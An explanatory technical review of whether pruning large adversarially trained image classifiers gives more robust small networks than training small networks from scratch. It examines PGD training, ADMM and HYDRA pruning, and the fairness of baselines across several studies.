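# Pruning large robust networks versus training small robust networks from scratch

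## What is being compared

Adversarial training teaches a neural network to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the network misclassifies them. For example, a car's vision system might mistake an altered stop sign for a speed limit sign. The trainer changes each image, within a fixed limit, to raise the network's error as much as possible, then trains the network on the changed image. The method works better in large networks than in small ones, but phones, cars, drones and medical wearables often have no room for a large network.

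Memory access is a large part of the problem with running large networks. Han, Tran and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, report that fetching one 32-bit number takes 640 picojoules from off-chip memory and 5 picojoules from on-chip memory. At 640 picojoules per fetch, a network with a billion connections, running 20 times a second, draws 12.8 watts for memory access alone.

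Suppose the device fixes the size of the network, and the goal is to get the most robust network of that size. One option is to train a network of the target size directly from random weights (the scratch baseline). The other is to train a much larger network, remove most of its weights, and train what is left for a while longer. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, argued for starting with the larger network to meet this goal. Training the larger network takes more compute, so the question is whether this produces a more robust network of the same final size and, if so, why.

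### Adversarial training and PGD

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $x$ for an image with correct label $y$, and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The perturbation $\delta$ can change each pixel value by at most $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. The attack chooses $\delta$ to maximise the loss (the inner maximum), and training chooses $\theta$ to minimise the resulting loss (the outer minimum). Most of the relevant experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. For these images $\varepsilon$ is usually 8/255,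 or eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale of each colour value.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which tells for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by a small fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss.
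4. Pull any value that has moved further than $\varepsilon$ from the original back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the pulling back and $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of allowed perturbations, one round is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\right)$$

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven rounds of step size 2 and a budget of 8. After the attack, the trainer updates the weights on the perturbed image as in ordinary training. Each update therefore needs about eight forward and backward passes through the network instead of one, so extra epochs (runs through the training set) add substantial computation.

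To test whether PGD is a good enough stand-in for the true maximum, the same team restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better, but it does not rule out isolated points with higher loss that these attacks fail to find.

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the finished network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The attack has to be stated because robust accuracy depends on it. The best CIFAR-10 network in the 2017 work had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, and its robust accuracy was 50.0% against seven rounds of PGD but 45.8% against twenty. Later studies often use AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks that is usually stronger than PGD alone.

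### The 2017 finding on capacity

There is a simple geometric reason to expect robustness to need a larger network. Suppose a straight line separates the points of two classes, and each point sits in a square as wide as the perturbation budget allows. The line will usually cut through some of the squares, and a boundary that avoids them all has to bend. A network that can represent the line may be unable to represent the bent boundary.

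Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by starting with a small convolutional network and repeatedly doubling its size. The first network had two filters in one layer, four in the next, and a hidden layer of 64 units. A filter is a small grid of weights that slides over the image and responds to a pattern. The small networks could learn to classify digits accurately with ordinary training, but when trained against PGD they gave every input the same label. Larger networks did not have this problem, and the loss on perturbed training images kept falling as capacity increased.

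*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* reports less dramatic results on CIFAR-10. It compares a ResNet, a standard image classifier with shortcut connections between layers, with a version ten times as wide, which has roughly a hundred times the weights. Under ordinary training, widening the network raised clean accuracy from 92.7% to 95.2%. Under adversarial training, it raised clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3% and robust accuracy from 43.7% to 45.8%, and lowered the loss on perturbed training images from 1.11 to 0.0218.

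A hundredfold increase in the number of weights produced an almost perfect fit to the training set but raised robust accuracy on new images by only about two points. The case for "significantly larger capacity" rests mainly on the collapse on MNIST and on the training loss. The CIFAR-10 test figures support it only weakly, and they are a sign that the wide network may have fitted the training images in ways that did not carry over to new ones. Extra capacity can make adversarial training easier to optimize without improving generalization much, and an explanation of why pruning works, if it does, could start from either optimization or generalization.

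Later work mostly agrees with the basic finding. Borji (2022), in *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks*, replicated it and added that size may not be enough for full robustness. Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, trained a small network from scratch with some of its connections missing. With 75% of the weights absent, an ordinarily trained network kept 92% of the accuracy of its dense counterpart, which has no weights forced to zero, while an adversarially trained network kept only 74% of its dense counterpart's robust accuracy. The difference shrank in larger networks but did not vanish.

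### Training, pruning and fine-tuning

The usual way to shrink a large network goes back to Han and colleagues, who worked with ordinary training. They trained a dense network, set every weight below a threshold to zero, and retrained the remaining weights from their existing values. The record of which weights are kept and which are removed is called the mask. They cut AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, from 61 million weights to 6.7 million with no loss of accuracy. This reduced the computation needed to use the network but not to train it, since retraining took 173 hours on top of the original 75.

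For a robust network the trainer puts the worst-case loss in place of the ordinary one, ideally at every stage. Choosing the mask then becomes the problem

$$m^*\in\underset{m\in\{0,1\}^p,\;\|m\|_0\le k}{\arg\min}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta\odot m,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

where $p$ is the number of weights, $k$ the number to keep, and $\odot$ multiplies each weight by its entry in the mask, 0 or 1. There are far too many masks to try, so every practical method takes a shortcut. The crudest keeps the weights with the largest absolute values. Sehwag and colleagues instead gave each weight an importance score, adjusted the scores by gradient descent on the adversarial loss, and kept the weights that scored highest.

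Methods also differ in when they prune. *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 26 methods, of which 15 prune after training, five during it and six before it. Most of the six in the "before" group still train the large network for a while first to find the mask.

The training budget of a pruned network has to include the training of the large network it came from. On CIFAR-10, the HYDRA schedule has 100 epochs of training for the large network, 20 for choosing the mask and 100 for fine-tuning. A scratch baseline trained for 100 epochs gets less than half as many, and each epoch takes less compute if the network is smaller.

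Pruning methods also differ in what they remove. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero, leaving a sparse network of the original shape. Structured pruning removes whole filters or neurons. Li, Kadav and colleagues (2016) explain in *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* that removing a filter also removes the feature map it produces and the part of every filter in the next layer that processes that map. They then copied the surviving weights into a smaller dense network, which runs on ordinary hardware as fast as any other network of that shape. A sparse network needs special software or chips for its zeros to save much time. However, unstructured pruning can pick weights individually and usually preserves more accuracy at the same pruning ratio (the fraction removed).

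### Three meanings of "the same size"

Two networks can have the same number of weights, the same number of filters, or the same amount of computation per image, and these conditions differ greatly.

VGG-16 is a plain stack of 13 convolutional layers followed by a few fully connected ones. The CIFAR-10 version in *HYDRA* has 15.3 million weights, so pruning 90% of them leaves 1.53 million.

A convolutional layer with $n_{\text{in}}$ input channels and $n_{\text{out}}$ filters of $k\times k$ pixels has $n_{\text{in}}\,n_{\text{out}}\,k^2$ weights. Multiplying the number of filters in every layer by a width factor $w$ changes both $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$, so the number of weights changes by a factor of $w^2$. *MobileNets* (2017), which describes a family of networks for phones, gives the same rule of thumb for weights and for computation. The first layer is an exception because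 its input always has three colour channels, but it holds fewer than 2,000 weights. A dense network with 1.53 million weights, a tenth of the full network's, therefore has $w=\sqrt{0.1}\approx 0.32$. At this width, a layer of 64 filters shrinks to about 20, and a layer of 512 to about 162.

Pruning 90% of the filters instead ($w=0.1$) leaves only about 1% of the convolution weights, or roughly 150,000. Both networks are "90% pruned", but one has ten times as many weights as the other.

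| Network | Filters per layer | Non-zero weights | Multiplications on ordinary hardware | Multiplications if hardware skips zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, unpruned | 100% | 15.3 million | 100% | 100% |
| 90% of weights pruned | 100% | 1.53 million | 100% | about 10% |
| Dense, $w=0.32$ | 32% | 1.53 million | about 10% | about 10% |
| 90% of filters pruned | 10% | about 0.15 million | about 1% | about 1% |

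The table assumes the same pruning ratio in every layer and leaves out the memory needed to record the positions of the surviving weights. Han and colleagues used 8 bits per convolution weight for this. With 32-bit weights, that adds a quarter to the storage, so a dense network with $w\approx 0.35$ would take up as much memory as the sparse VGG-16.

If the ratio differs between layers, the reductions in weights and computation differ even more. Li and colleagues' per-layer figures for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 show that the last three convolutional layers hold nearly half of the weights but do about 9% of the arithmetic, because their feature maps are only two pixels on a side. The pruned network in that study had 64% fewer weights but only 34% fewer operations. The gap also occurs without pruning. In *GRAPE*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a network with 21.4% fewer weights than a standard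 ResNet-18 but within 1% of its computation.

The choice of measure can decide which network looks better. When Sehwag and colleagues removed the smallest 90% of the weights from an adversarially trained VGG-16, robust accuracy under PGD fell from 51.9% to 47.7%. When they removed half of the filters, also by magnitude, it fell to 34.7%. By the square rule, the second network still has about a quarter of its convolution weights, two and a half times as many as the first, so the sparse network does much better per weight. But on a chip that cannot skip zeros, the sparse network does about four times as much arithmetic as the filter-pruned one. If computation is the limit, the sparse network should be compared with a much wider dense network.

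Filter pruning allows a direct comparison with a network trained from scratch. In the 2019 experiments of Ye and colleagues, pruning from $w=4$ to $w=1$ keeps a quarter of the filters in each layer and about a sixteenth of the convolution weights. The pruned network has the same shape as one built at $w=1$, so the two match in weights, filters and computation. An unstructured pruned network has no equally obvious baseline, but there are two candidates. One is a narrower dense network with the same number of weights, which is what an engineer without special hardware would build. The other is a sparse network of the original shape, trained from random weights with the same number set to zero. The pruned network could beat the narrower dense one because wide sparse layers suit adversarial training better than narrow dense ones, even if training the large network first didn't help.

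Hence there are two separate questions. Is a pruned network more robust than a scratch baseline of equal size? And if so, does the extra capacity during training cause the difference? Answering the first requires only a fair measurement that specifies the attack and the kind of size being compared. Ye and colleagues found that pruned networks were more robust, and suggested over-parameterization as the likely cause, because large networks converge well under adversarial training while small ones often get stuck. The collapse on MNIST makes this explanation plausible, but their pruned networks also started fine-tuning from inherited weights, and pruning may itself curb overfitting. Unequal training budgets could also produce a gap, although they tried to guard against this by doubling the training time of scratch networks whose loss was still falling.

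Pruning can increase or reduce robustness, depending on the setting. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) contrasts a study in which heavy magnitude pruning reduced robustness with one in which structured pruning increased it without adversarial training. It attributes the difference to what the researchers pruned, when, by which criterion and under which kind of training. To attribute a gain in robustness to the extra initial capacity, an experiment must vary only the network's starting size and hold those choices, the final size and the training budget fixed.

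## Pruned networks against small dense networks

In 2019, two groups compared pruned robust networks with small dense networks trained from scratch, and both found the pruned networks more robust. Both groups removed whole filters, so a pruned network could have the same shape as the dense network it was compared with. Excluding cases where the dense network failed to train, pruning improved robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.4 to 4.9 points. Few researchers have repeated the comparison since, and their results conflict. The largest set of later results, from 2023, shows no gain on average.

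### Pruning during adversarial training

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019) pruned the network gradually during adversarial training instead of cutting it once afterwards. *Second Rethinking of Network Pruning in the Adversarial Setting*, which describes this method, is an early version of the paper that argued for starting with a larger network. Gradual pruning is hard to do with gradient descent because training changes weights in small steps, but a limit on the number of filters is all-or-nothing and gives no gradient.

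Their solution was the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which keeps two copies of the weights in each layer $i$. Adversarial training can change the first copy, $\theta_i$, freely. The second copy, $z_i$, must always respect the size limit. The problem becomes

$$\min_{\theta,\,z}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta_i=z_i,\;\; z_i\in S_i$$

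where $S_i$ contains every setting of the layer's weights with no more than the allowed number of non-zero filters. A third quantity, $u_i$, keeps a running total of how far apart the two copies have been. For each batch of images, the method goes through four steps:

1. Perturb the images with PGD.
2. Update $\theta$ by gradient descent on the adversarial loss plus a penalty, $\frac{\rho}{2}\sum_i\|\theta_i-z_i+u_i\|^2$, which pulls the free copy towards the sparse one. The constant $\rho$ sets the strength of the pull.
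3. Project $\theta_i+u_i$ onto $S_i$. For filter pruning, this means adding up the squared weights in each filter, keeping the filters with the largest totals and setting the rest to zero. The result is the new $z_i$.
4. Add the remaining difference, $\theta_i-z_i$, to $u_i$.

If step 3 drops a filter but the adversarial loss keeps its weights away from zero, $u_i$ grows for that filter and the penalty pulls its weights toward zero more strongly. The filter's total in step 3 also grows, so step 3 can later keep it and drop another filter instead. The choice of filters can therefore still change for a while, and the network can adapt to losing the others before they are removed. Since the loss of a deep network is not convex, ADMM can at best find a local optimum.

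The same method can also remove individual weights, or the weights at the same position in every filter of a layer. Filter pruning did worst of the three in the researchers' tests on CIFAR-10, but they used it for the main comparison because it is easier to implement on hardware.

### The results by width

Ye and colleagues tested LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and a ResNet on CIFAR-10. They trained each at widths of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, then pruned every network to all the smaller widths. A network at $w=1$ can therefore be pruned from any of four larger networks, but one at $w=8$ only from the network at $w=16$.

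The ResNet at $w=16$ is a standard ResNet-18 with about 11 million weights. The number of weights grows roughly with the square of $w$, so the network has about 2.8 million at $w=8$, 700,000 at $w=4$, 175,000 at $w=2$ and 44,000 at $w=1$. The $w=8$ network is already small by ordinary standards, and the $w=1$ network has four filters in its first layer.

The table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy, in per cent. The attack is PGD, with 40 steps and a maximum perturbation of 0.3 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1) for MNIST, and 10 steps and a maximum perturbation of 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Ranges cover the results for different parent networks.

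| Network | $w$ | Trained from scratch | Pruned from a larger network | Gain in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1 | 11.35 / 11.35 | 96.2–97.3 / 87.8–92.2* | 76 to 81 |
| | 2 | 11.35 / 11.35 | 97.7–98.3 / 90.0–93.9 | 79 to 83 |
| | 4 | 98.15 / 91.38 | 98.9 / 94.3–94.8 | 2.9 to 3.4 |
| | 8 | 98.85 / 93.51 | 99.01 / 95.44 | 1.9 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 10.00 / 10.00 | 50.3–53.3 / 31.3–32.4 | 21 to 22 |
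| | 2 | 55.03 / 33.29 | 62.1–62.8 / 34.5–35.6 | 1.2 to 2.3 |
| | 4 | 65.01 / 36.30 | 70.5–70.6 / 37.9 | 1.6 |
| | 8 | 72.80 / 37.67 | 71.93 / 39.00 | 1.3 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 57.16 / 34.40 | 64.2–64.5 / 37.8–38.0 | 3.4 to 3.6 |
| | 2 | 71.16 / 42.45 | 71.8–73.4 / 42.9–43.2 | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| | 4 | 77.35 / 44.99 | 78.1–78.9 / 45.5–47.2 | 0.5 to 2.2 |
| | 8 | 72.26 / 47.28 | 81.83 / 48.00 | 0.7 |

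\* Without the parent at $w=2$, which had itself failed to train, so that pruning it gave 11.35% again.

The very large gains from pruning all occur where the network trained from scratch collapsed into a constant classifier, which gives every image the same label. These collapsed networks score 11.35% on MNIST, the share of ones among the test digits, and 10% on CIFAR-10, the share of each class. Once the scratch network is large enough to train, the gain drops to a few points or less. In the ResNets, it is about three and a half points at $w=1$ and mostly below one point at larger $w$. The exception is the $w=4$ network pruned from a full ResNet-18, which gained 2.2 points.

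In the abstract of the published version, Ye and colleagues wrote that a small network trained from scratch can achieve neither robustness nor high clean accuracy. This is true of the three networks that collapsed, but it's hard to reconcile with the ResNet at $w=8$, which was trained from scratch and came within 0.7 points of the pruned network's robust accuracy.

That ResNet's clean accuracy looks very low, at 72.26% against 81.83% for the pruned network. But the narrower scratch network at $w=4$ reached 77.35%, and clean accuracy rises with width everywhere else in the ResNet results. A misprint or a badly chosen checkpoint seems more likely than a real drop, so this gap probably shouldn't count for much. The clean-accuracy gains in the smallest networks are more believable because they appear with several parent networks. They are about seven points for both the ResNet at $w=1$ and LeNet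 on CIFAR-10 at $w=2$.

A ResNet pruned to $w=1$ has a robust accuracy of at most 38.0%, while one trained from scratch at $w=2$ reaches 42.5%. If the wider network is small enough to use, widening therefore helps more than pruning. On MNIST, pruning helps more. The network pruned from $w=8$ to $w=1$ reaches 92.2%, slightly better than a network trained from scratch at $w=4$ with about sixteen times as many weights.

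### How far to trust the MNIST collapse

The MNIST gap of 80 points partly depends on how the weights were initialized. Ye and colleagues trained the network at $w=1$ with every combination of seven weight initialization schemes and three optimizer settings, running each combination ten times for 300 epochs. In 19 of the 21 combinations, every run collapsed. The other two both used the Adam optimizer. With uniform initialization, the ten runs averaged 78.86% clean accuracy and 70.47% robust accuracy. With Kaiming normal initialization, only one of the ten runs succeeded, and the averages were 19.68% clean and 19.02% robust.

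The paper concludes that even these exceptions were much worse than a pruned network, but it compares averages that include collapsed runs. If nine of the ten Kaiming runs scored 11.35%, the successful one must have reached about 94.7% clean and 88.1% robust accuracy. That robust accuracy is slightly higher than the 87.8% of the network pruned from $w=16$ and four points below that of the best pruned network. The uniform average would fit eight runs at about 96% clean and 85% robust accuracy plus two collapsed runs, although the paper doesn't give the individual results.

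So most of the gap at $w=1$ comes from training runs that never get started. Why so many fail is a question about optimization in tiny networks, but trying other initial weights and keeping a run that works avoids the problem with little extra compute. The pruned network may still have an advantage of a few points after that.

### Larger parents are not always better

A larger parent did not always give a better pruned network, so the results only partly support the idea that extra capacity during training is what helps. On MNIST, pruning to $w=1$ gave a robust accuracy of 89.4% from a parent at $w=4$, 92.2% from $w=8$ and 87.8% from $w=16$. Pruning to $w=2$ was also four points better from $w=8$ than from $w=16$. LeNet on CIFAR-10 did best at $w=1$ with a parent at $w=4$. In the ResNets, the four parents gave almost the same result at $w=1$, from 37.8% to 38.0%, even though the largest parent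 has 64 times as many weights as the smallest. The larger parent clearly helped only at $w=4$.

A likely reason is that a larger parent starts out more robust but loses more in pruning. Going from $w=16$ to $w=1$ removes 15 of every 16 filters, or more than 99% of the weights. An appendix to the preprint gives some evidence for this. The team pruned the ResNets in the ordinary way, after training, and then retrained them. (Without retraining, almost all of them fell to 10%.) At $w=1$, the network pruned from the smallest parent reached 38.05% robust accuracy, as good as anything ADMM achieved, but the one from the largest parent reached 36.18%. ADMM reached 37.99% from that same large parent, which suggests that gradual pruning matters mainly when a large share of the weights is removed.

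At $w=1$, ordinary pruning still beat the scratch baseline for every parent network. But when the parent was the full ResNet-18, it did worse than scratch training at two larger sizes, with 42.14% against 42.45% at $w=2$ and 46.4% against 47.28% at $w=8$. Above the smallest size, the choice of pruning method can therefore determine whether pruning beats training from scratch.

### Was the baseline fair?

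Ye and colleagues trained their scratch networks with some care. They trained the CIFAR-10 networks for 300 epochs, cutting the learning rate tenfold at epoch 80 and again at epoch 150. They doubled the training time only if the loss was still falling at the end.

This rule probably doesn't equalize the training budgets. After epoch 150 the learning rate is a hundredth of its original value, so by epoch 300 the loss can look flat even in a network that would gain from a second full schedule. The paper also doesn't list which networks got the extra epochs or how long the ADMM phase lasted, so readers can't work out the two training budgets. Researchers have looked more closely at how to match budgets properly in ordinary training.

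The team also picked each network's checkpoint using the test images, taking the one with the lowest average of clean and adversarial loss. This makes all the accuracies slightly too high, but it probably doesn't favour either side by much, since the same rule applied to both. At $w=1$ there are four pruned networks and one scratch network, so quoting only the best pruned result would favour pruning. The ranges in the table avoid this, but each number in them still comes from one run, without error bars.

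### VGG-16 in the second 2019 study

In *Towards Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Sehwag, Wang and colleagues used a simpler pruning method. They adversarially trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, then pruned it in 40 rounds, each time removing the filters with the smallest total weight and fine-tuning for five epochs. The fine-tuning has to be adversarial too. With ordinary fine-tuning, robust accuracy fell to 2.8% after 75% of the filters were removed, and to zero after 90%.

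For the baselines, they removed the same fraction of filters at random from every layer and trained the remaining network from scratch. They then repeated the comparison without adversarial training. Each cell below lists the scratch network's result first and the pruned network's second. The attack is PGD with ten rounds, and the weight counts are calculated as if every layer shrinks equally.

| Filters removed | Weights left (approx.) | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Clean accuracy, ordinary training |
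|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.8 million | 44.9 / 45.3 | 78.3 / 80.5 | 92.7 / 93.8 |
| 75% | 1 million | 42.7 / 47.6 | 72.1 / 75.5 | 89.9 / 91.8 |
| 90% | 0.15 million | 37.8 / 41.6 | 59.2 / 69.0 | 84.7 / 88.9 |

The pruned networks did better than the small dense networks in every row. The gain in robust accuracy was negligible with 50% of filters removed and four to five points at the higher ratios, which is more than Ye and colleagues found in ResNets of similar size. Their ResNet at $w=2$ has about as many weights as the VGG-16 with 90% of its filters removed, but the gain from pruning there was less than one point.

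Sehwag and colleagues argued that pruning helps more when the network must be robust as well as accurate. They cited the results at a 90% pruning ratio, where the pruned network's clean accuracy is 9.8 points higher than the scratch network's with adversarial training and 4.2 points higher without it. But adversarially trained networks make many more errors to start with. The pruned network made 24% fewer errors on clean images than the scratch network under adversarial training (31.0% against 40.8%), and 27% fewer under ordinary training (11.1% against 15.3%). The proportional reduction is also larger under ordinary training at the other two ratios. By this measure, there is no sign that adversarial training makes pruning especially useful for clean accuracy.

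There are several reasons to be cautious about these figures. The 40 rounds of fine-tuning add up to 200 epochs on top of the parent's training, and the paper doesn't report how long the scratch networks trained. It also reports no repeated runs. Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. The clean accuracy of the network with 75% of its filters removed is 75.5% in one table and 78.5% in another, and the text gives the largest robust gain as 3.8 points where the table implies 4.9.

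The unpruned VGG-16 had a robust accuracy of 43.3%, lower than both the 44.9% of a half-width network trained from scratch and the 47.6% of its own pruned version. The pruned network's advantage therefore can't have come from the superior robustness of the large network, which was the least robust of the three. Robust overfitting is one possible cause of the large network's low accuracy, in which case pruning and fine-tuning may have repaired the effects of training it for too long. The same group's unpruned VGG-16 in *HYDRA*, a year later, reached 51.9%, so the 2019 network was probably far from the best that the architecture could do.

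The pruned and scratch networks may have had different shapes. The researchers left out the 90% result for another architecture because pruning had removed every filter in some layers. This would rarely happen if they had cut each layer by the same fraction, so they may have ranked filters across the whole network. If so, the pruned VGG-16 could have had more filters in the layers where they were most useful, while its baseline was narrowed by the same fraction in every layer. Part of the gain would then come from better layer widths, which a network trained from scratch could also use.

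VGG-16 may also have been a favourable case for pruning. When the team removed 90% of the filters from a Wide ResNet, its robust accuracy fell from 42.6% to 34.3%, compared with a fall of only 1.7 points in VGG-16. They didn't train small versions of the Wide ResNet from scratch.

### Later comparisons

A year later, in *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity*, Wang, Liao and colleagues (2020) retrained pruned networks from random weights to see whether the inherited weights mattered. They tested the networks against PGD with 100 iterations. Inherited weights helped when the pruning algorithm chose how much to keep in each layer, but not in plain filter pruning, which removes the same share from every layer. Plain filter pruning is the case closest to the experiments of Ye and colleagues.

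The pruned networks closely match the earlier ones. Wang and colleagues' VGG-16, with 90% of its filters removed, had a clean accuracy of 69.4% and a robust accuracy of 41.2%, compared with 69.0% and 41.6% for Sehwag and colleagues. If inherited weights made no difference, a network of this shape trained from scratch presumably also came close to 41% robust accuracy, well above the 37.8% that Sehwag and colleagues got from scratch training. The two studies therefore seem to disagree mainly about how good the small scratch network can be.

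*Robust Binary Models by Pruning Randomly-initialized Networks* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) provides the strongest later evidence for pruning. Its main subject is a different method, but its baselines include small dense networks with fewer channels than the original network and about as many weights as a network with 99% of its individual weights removed. The paper measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack instead of PGD.

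| Architecture and data | Small dense network | Pruned with HYDRA | Unpruned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 38.81 | 42.73 | 43.26 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 28.13 | 40.20 | 41.50 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 26.03 | 44.14 | 43.24 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 27.68 | 33.00 | 36.63 |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet100 | 25.40 | 43.18 | 53.92 |

CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, and ImageNet100 has a hundred classes of larger photographs. The perturbation budget was 4/255 for CIFAR-100 and 2/255 for ImageNet100. HYDRA's advantage is 12 to 18 points in three of the five rows. With ResNet-34, it is about 4 points on CIFAR-10 and about 5 on CIFAR-100, close to the largest gain from filter pruning in the 2019 experiments where the baseline trained successfully.

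HYDRA's networks are wide and sparse while the baselines are narrow and dense, so HYDRA's advantage could come from this difference in shape alone. On hardware that can't skip zeros, the sparse network also does roughly a hundred times as much arithmetic as the dense one.

Some of the dense baselines also look badly trained. Liu and colleagues tested versions of the same small networks in which each weight could take only two values. On CIFAR-10, this restriction lowered the small ResNet-34's robust accuracy from 38.81% to 26.03%, as expected, but raised the small ResNet-18's from 28.13% to 30.35% and the small ResNet-50's from 26.03% to 32.25%. Apart from differences of scale, a network with unrestricted weights can represent everything its two-valued version can, so with better training the unrestricted networks should have done at least as well. The gap of about four points between the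 pruned and small dense ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 is therefore more trustworthy than the gaps of 12 and 18 points for the other two architectures.

Not every pruning method beat the small dense network. ATMC, which extends the ADMM approach with other kinds of compression, reached at most 34.58% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-34, four points below the small dense network. It was also about two points behind on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet100. It beat the small dense network with ResNet-18, but that baseline was one of the doubtful ones.

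The most extensive comparison of filter-pruned and small dense networks also comes from research on another subject. *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) develops networks that send each image through one of several sub-networks. Its baselines were a half-width dense network trained from scratch and a full-width network pruned to the same computation per image with a filter-pruning version of HYDRA. All the networks were trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalizes changes in the network's predictions when the image changes. Each figure is the average of three runs, and the attack in the table is PGD with 50 rounds.

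| Data | Architecture | Small dense network | Pruned network | Gain from pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 48.12 | 47.93 | −0.19 |
| | Wide ResNet | 50.66 | 48.95 | −1.71 |
| | VGG-16 | 45.72 | 46.13 | +0.41 |
| | DenseNet | 38.07 | 37.73 | −0.34 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 26.41 | 26.13 | −0.28 |
| | Wide ResNet | 26.30 | 25.83 | −0.47 |
| | VGG-16 | 20.58 | 21.12 | +0.54 |
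| | DenseNet | 16.86 | 17.72 | +0.86 |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet-18 | 36.29 | 36.11 | −0.18 |
| | Wide ResNet | 37.09 | 37.32 | +0.23 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 41.19 | 40.87 | −0.32 |
| | Wide ResNet | 41.72 | 39.88 | −1.84 |

The small dense network was more robust in eight of the twelve cases, and its average lead across all twelve was 0.27 points. Under AutoAttack, which Chen and colleagues ran on both CIFAR datasets with ResNet-18 and the Wide ResNet, it was more robust in all four cases, by 0.13 to 0.26 points. Each type of network had higher clean accuracy in six cases. The pruned networks had no overall advantage even though they got 200 epochs, 100 for choosing the mask and 100 for fine-tuning, while the small dense networks got 100.

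By default, Chen and colleagues trained with a weak attack of only two PGD rounds. When they used ten on CIFAR-10, the small dense networks were still more accurate under AutoAttack, by 0.6 points for ResNet-18 and 0.2 for the Wide ResNet. They also tried widths of 0.2 and 0.8 with both architectures, and the small dense network did better each time, by 0.6 to 1.2 points. At a width of 0.2, a ResNet-18 has about 450,000 weights, within the range of sizes Ye and colleagues tested. The paper lists nearly the same amount of computation for this network as for the half-width one, but it should be about a sixth as much, so at least one entry must be wrong.

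The half-width ResNet-18 is the same size as the ResNet at $w=8$ in the 2019 study by Ye and colleagues. In that study, the pruned network had a robust accuracy of 48.00% and the network trained from scratch had 47.28%. In the 2023 study, the figures were 47.93% and 48.12%. The training methods and the number of attack rounds differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the pattern is the same as with VGG-16 at 90%. The pruned networks have similar accuracy in both studies, and whether pruning does better than training from scratch depends on the quality of the scratch baseline.

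The repeated runs also give some idea of how much chance affects these numbers. For the small ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation over three runs was between 0.09 and 0.17 points. If the 2019 networks varied this little, a difference of 0.7 points between two single runs would probably be real, though too small to justify much extra training. Smaller networks may vary more, and the MNIST runs at $w=1$ are an extreme example.

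The large networks pruned in the 2023 comparison may not have been robust. Chen and colleagues state that they followed HYDRA's original procedure, which should begin with adversarial training of the large network, but they describe only the choice of mask and the fine-tuning. If they skipped the adversarial training, the comparison is weak evidence about the advantage of starting from a robust network. Even with a robust starting network, halving the width is a mild cut, and the 2019 studies also found little benefit from pruning at that ratio. The 2023 experiments included neither a 90% cut nor a network as small as the ResNet at $w=1$.

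More recent studies of pruning and robustness mostly leave out the small dense baseline. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025), for instance, describes filter-level pruning of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. After fine-tuning, robust accuracy fell much faster than clean accuracy as the pruning ratio rose, and adversarial fine-tuning didn't prevent this. The experiment measures how much accuracy a large network loses when it is pruned. A small network trained from scratch has less capacity and may be just as fragile, so the result doesn't show which of the two an engineer should choose.

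## Pruned networks against sparse networks trained from scratch

Small dense networks differ in shape from networks pruned weight by weight. A sparse network trained from scratch is a closer match if it has the original network's shape, with most weights fixed at zero from the start and the rest trained from random values.

Pruning a large robust network beat the simplest sparse baseline trained from scratch by about four points with 90% of the weights removed, and by 17 points with 99% removed. Better-designed sparse networks close most or all of the gap at 90%, and they don't require training a large dense network.

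### HYDRA against a fixed mask

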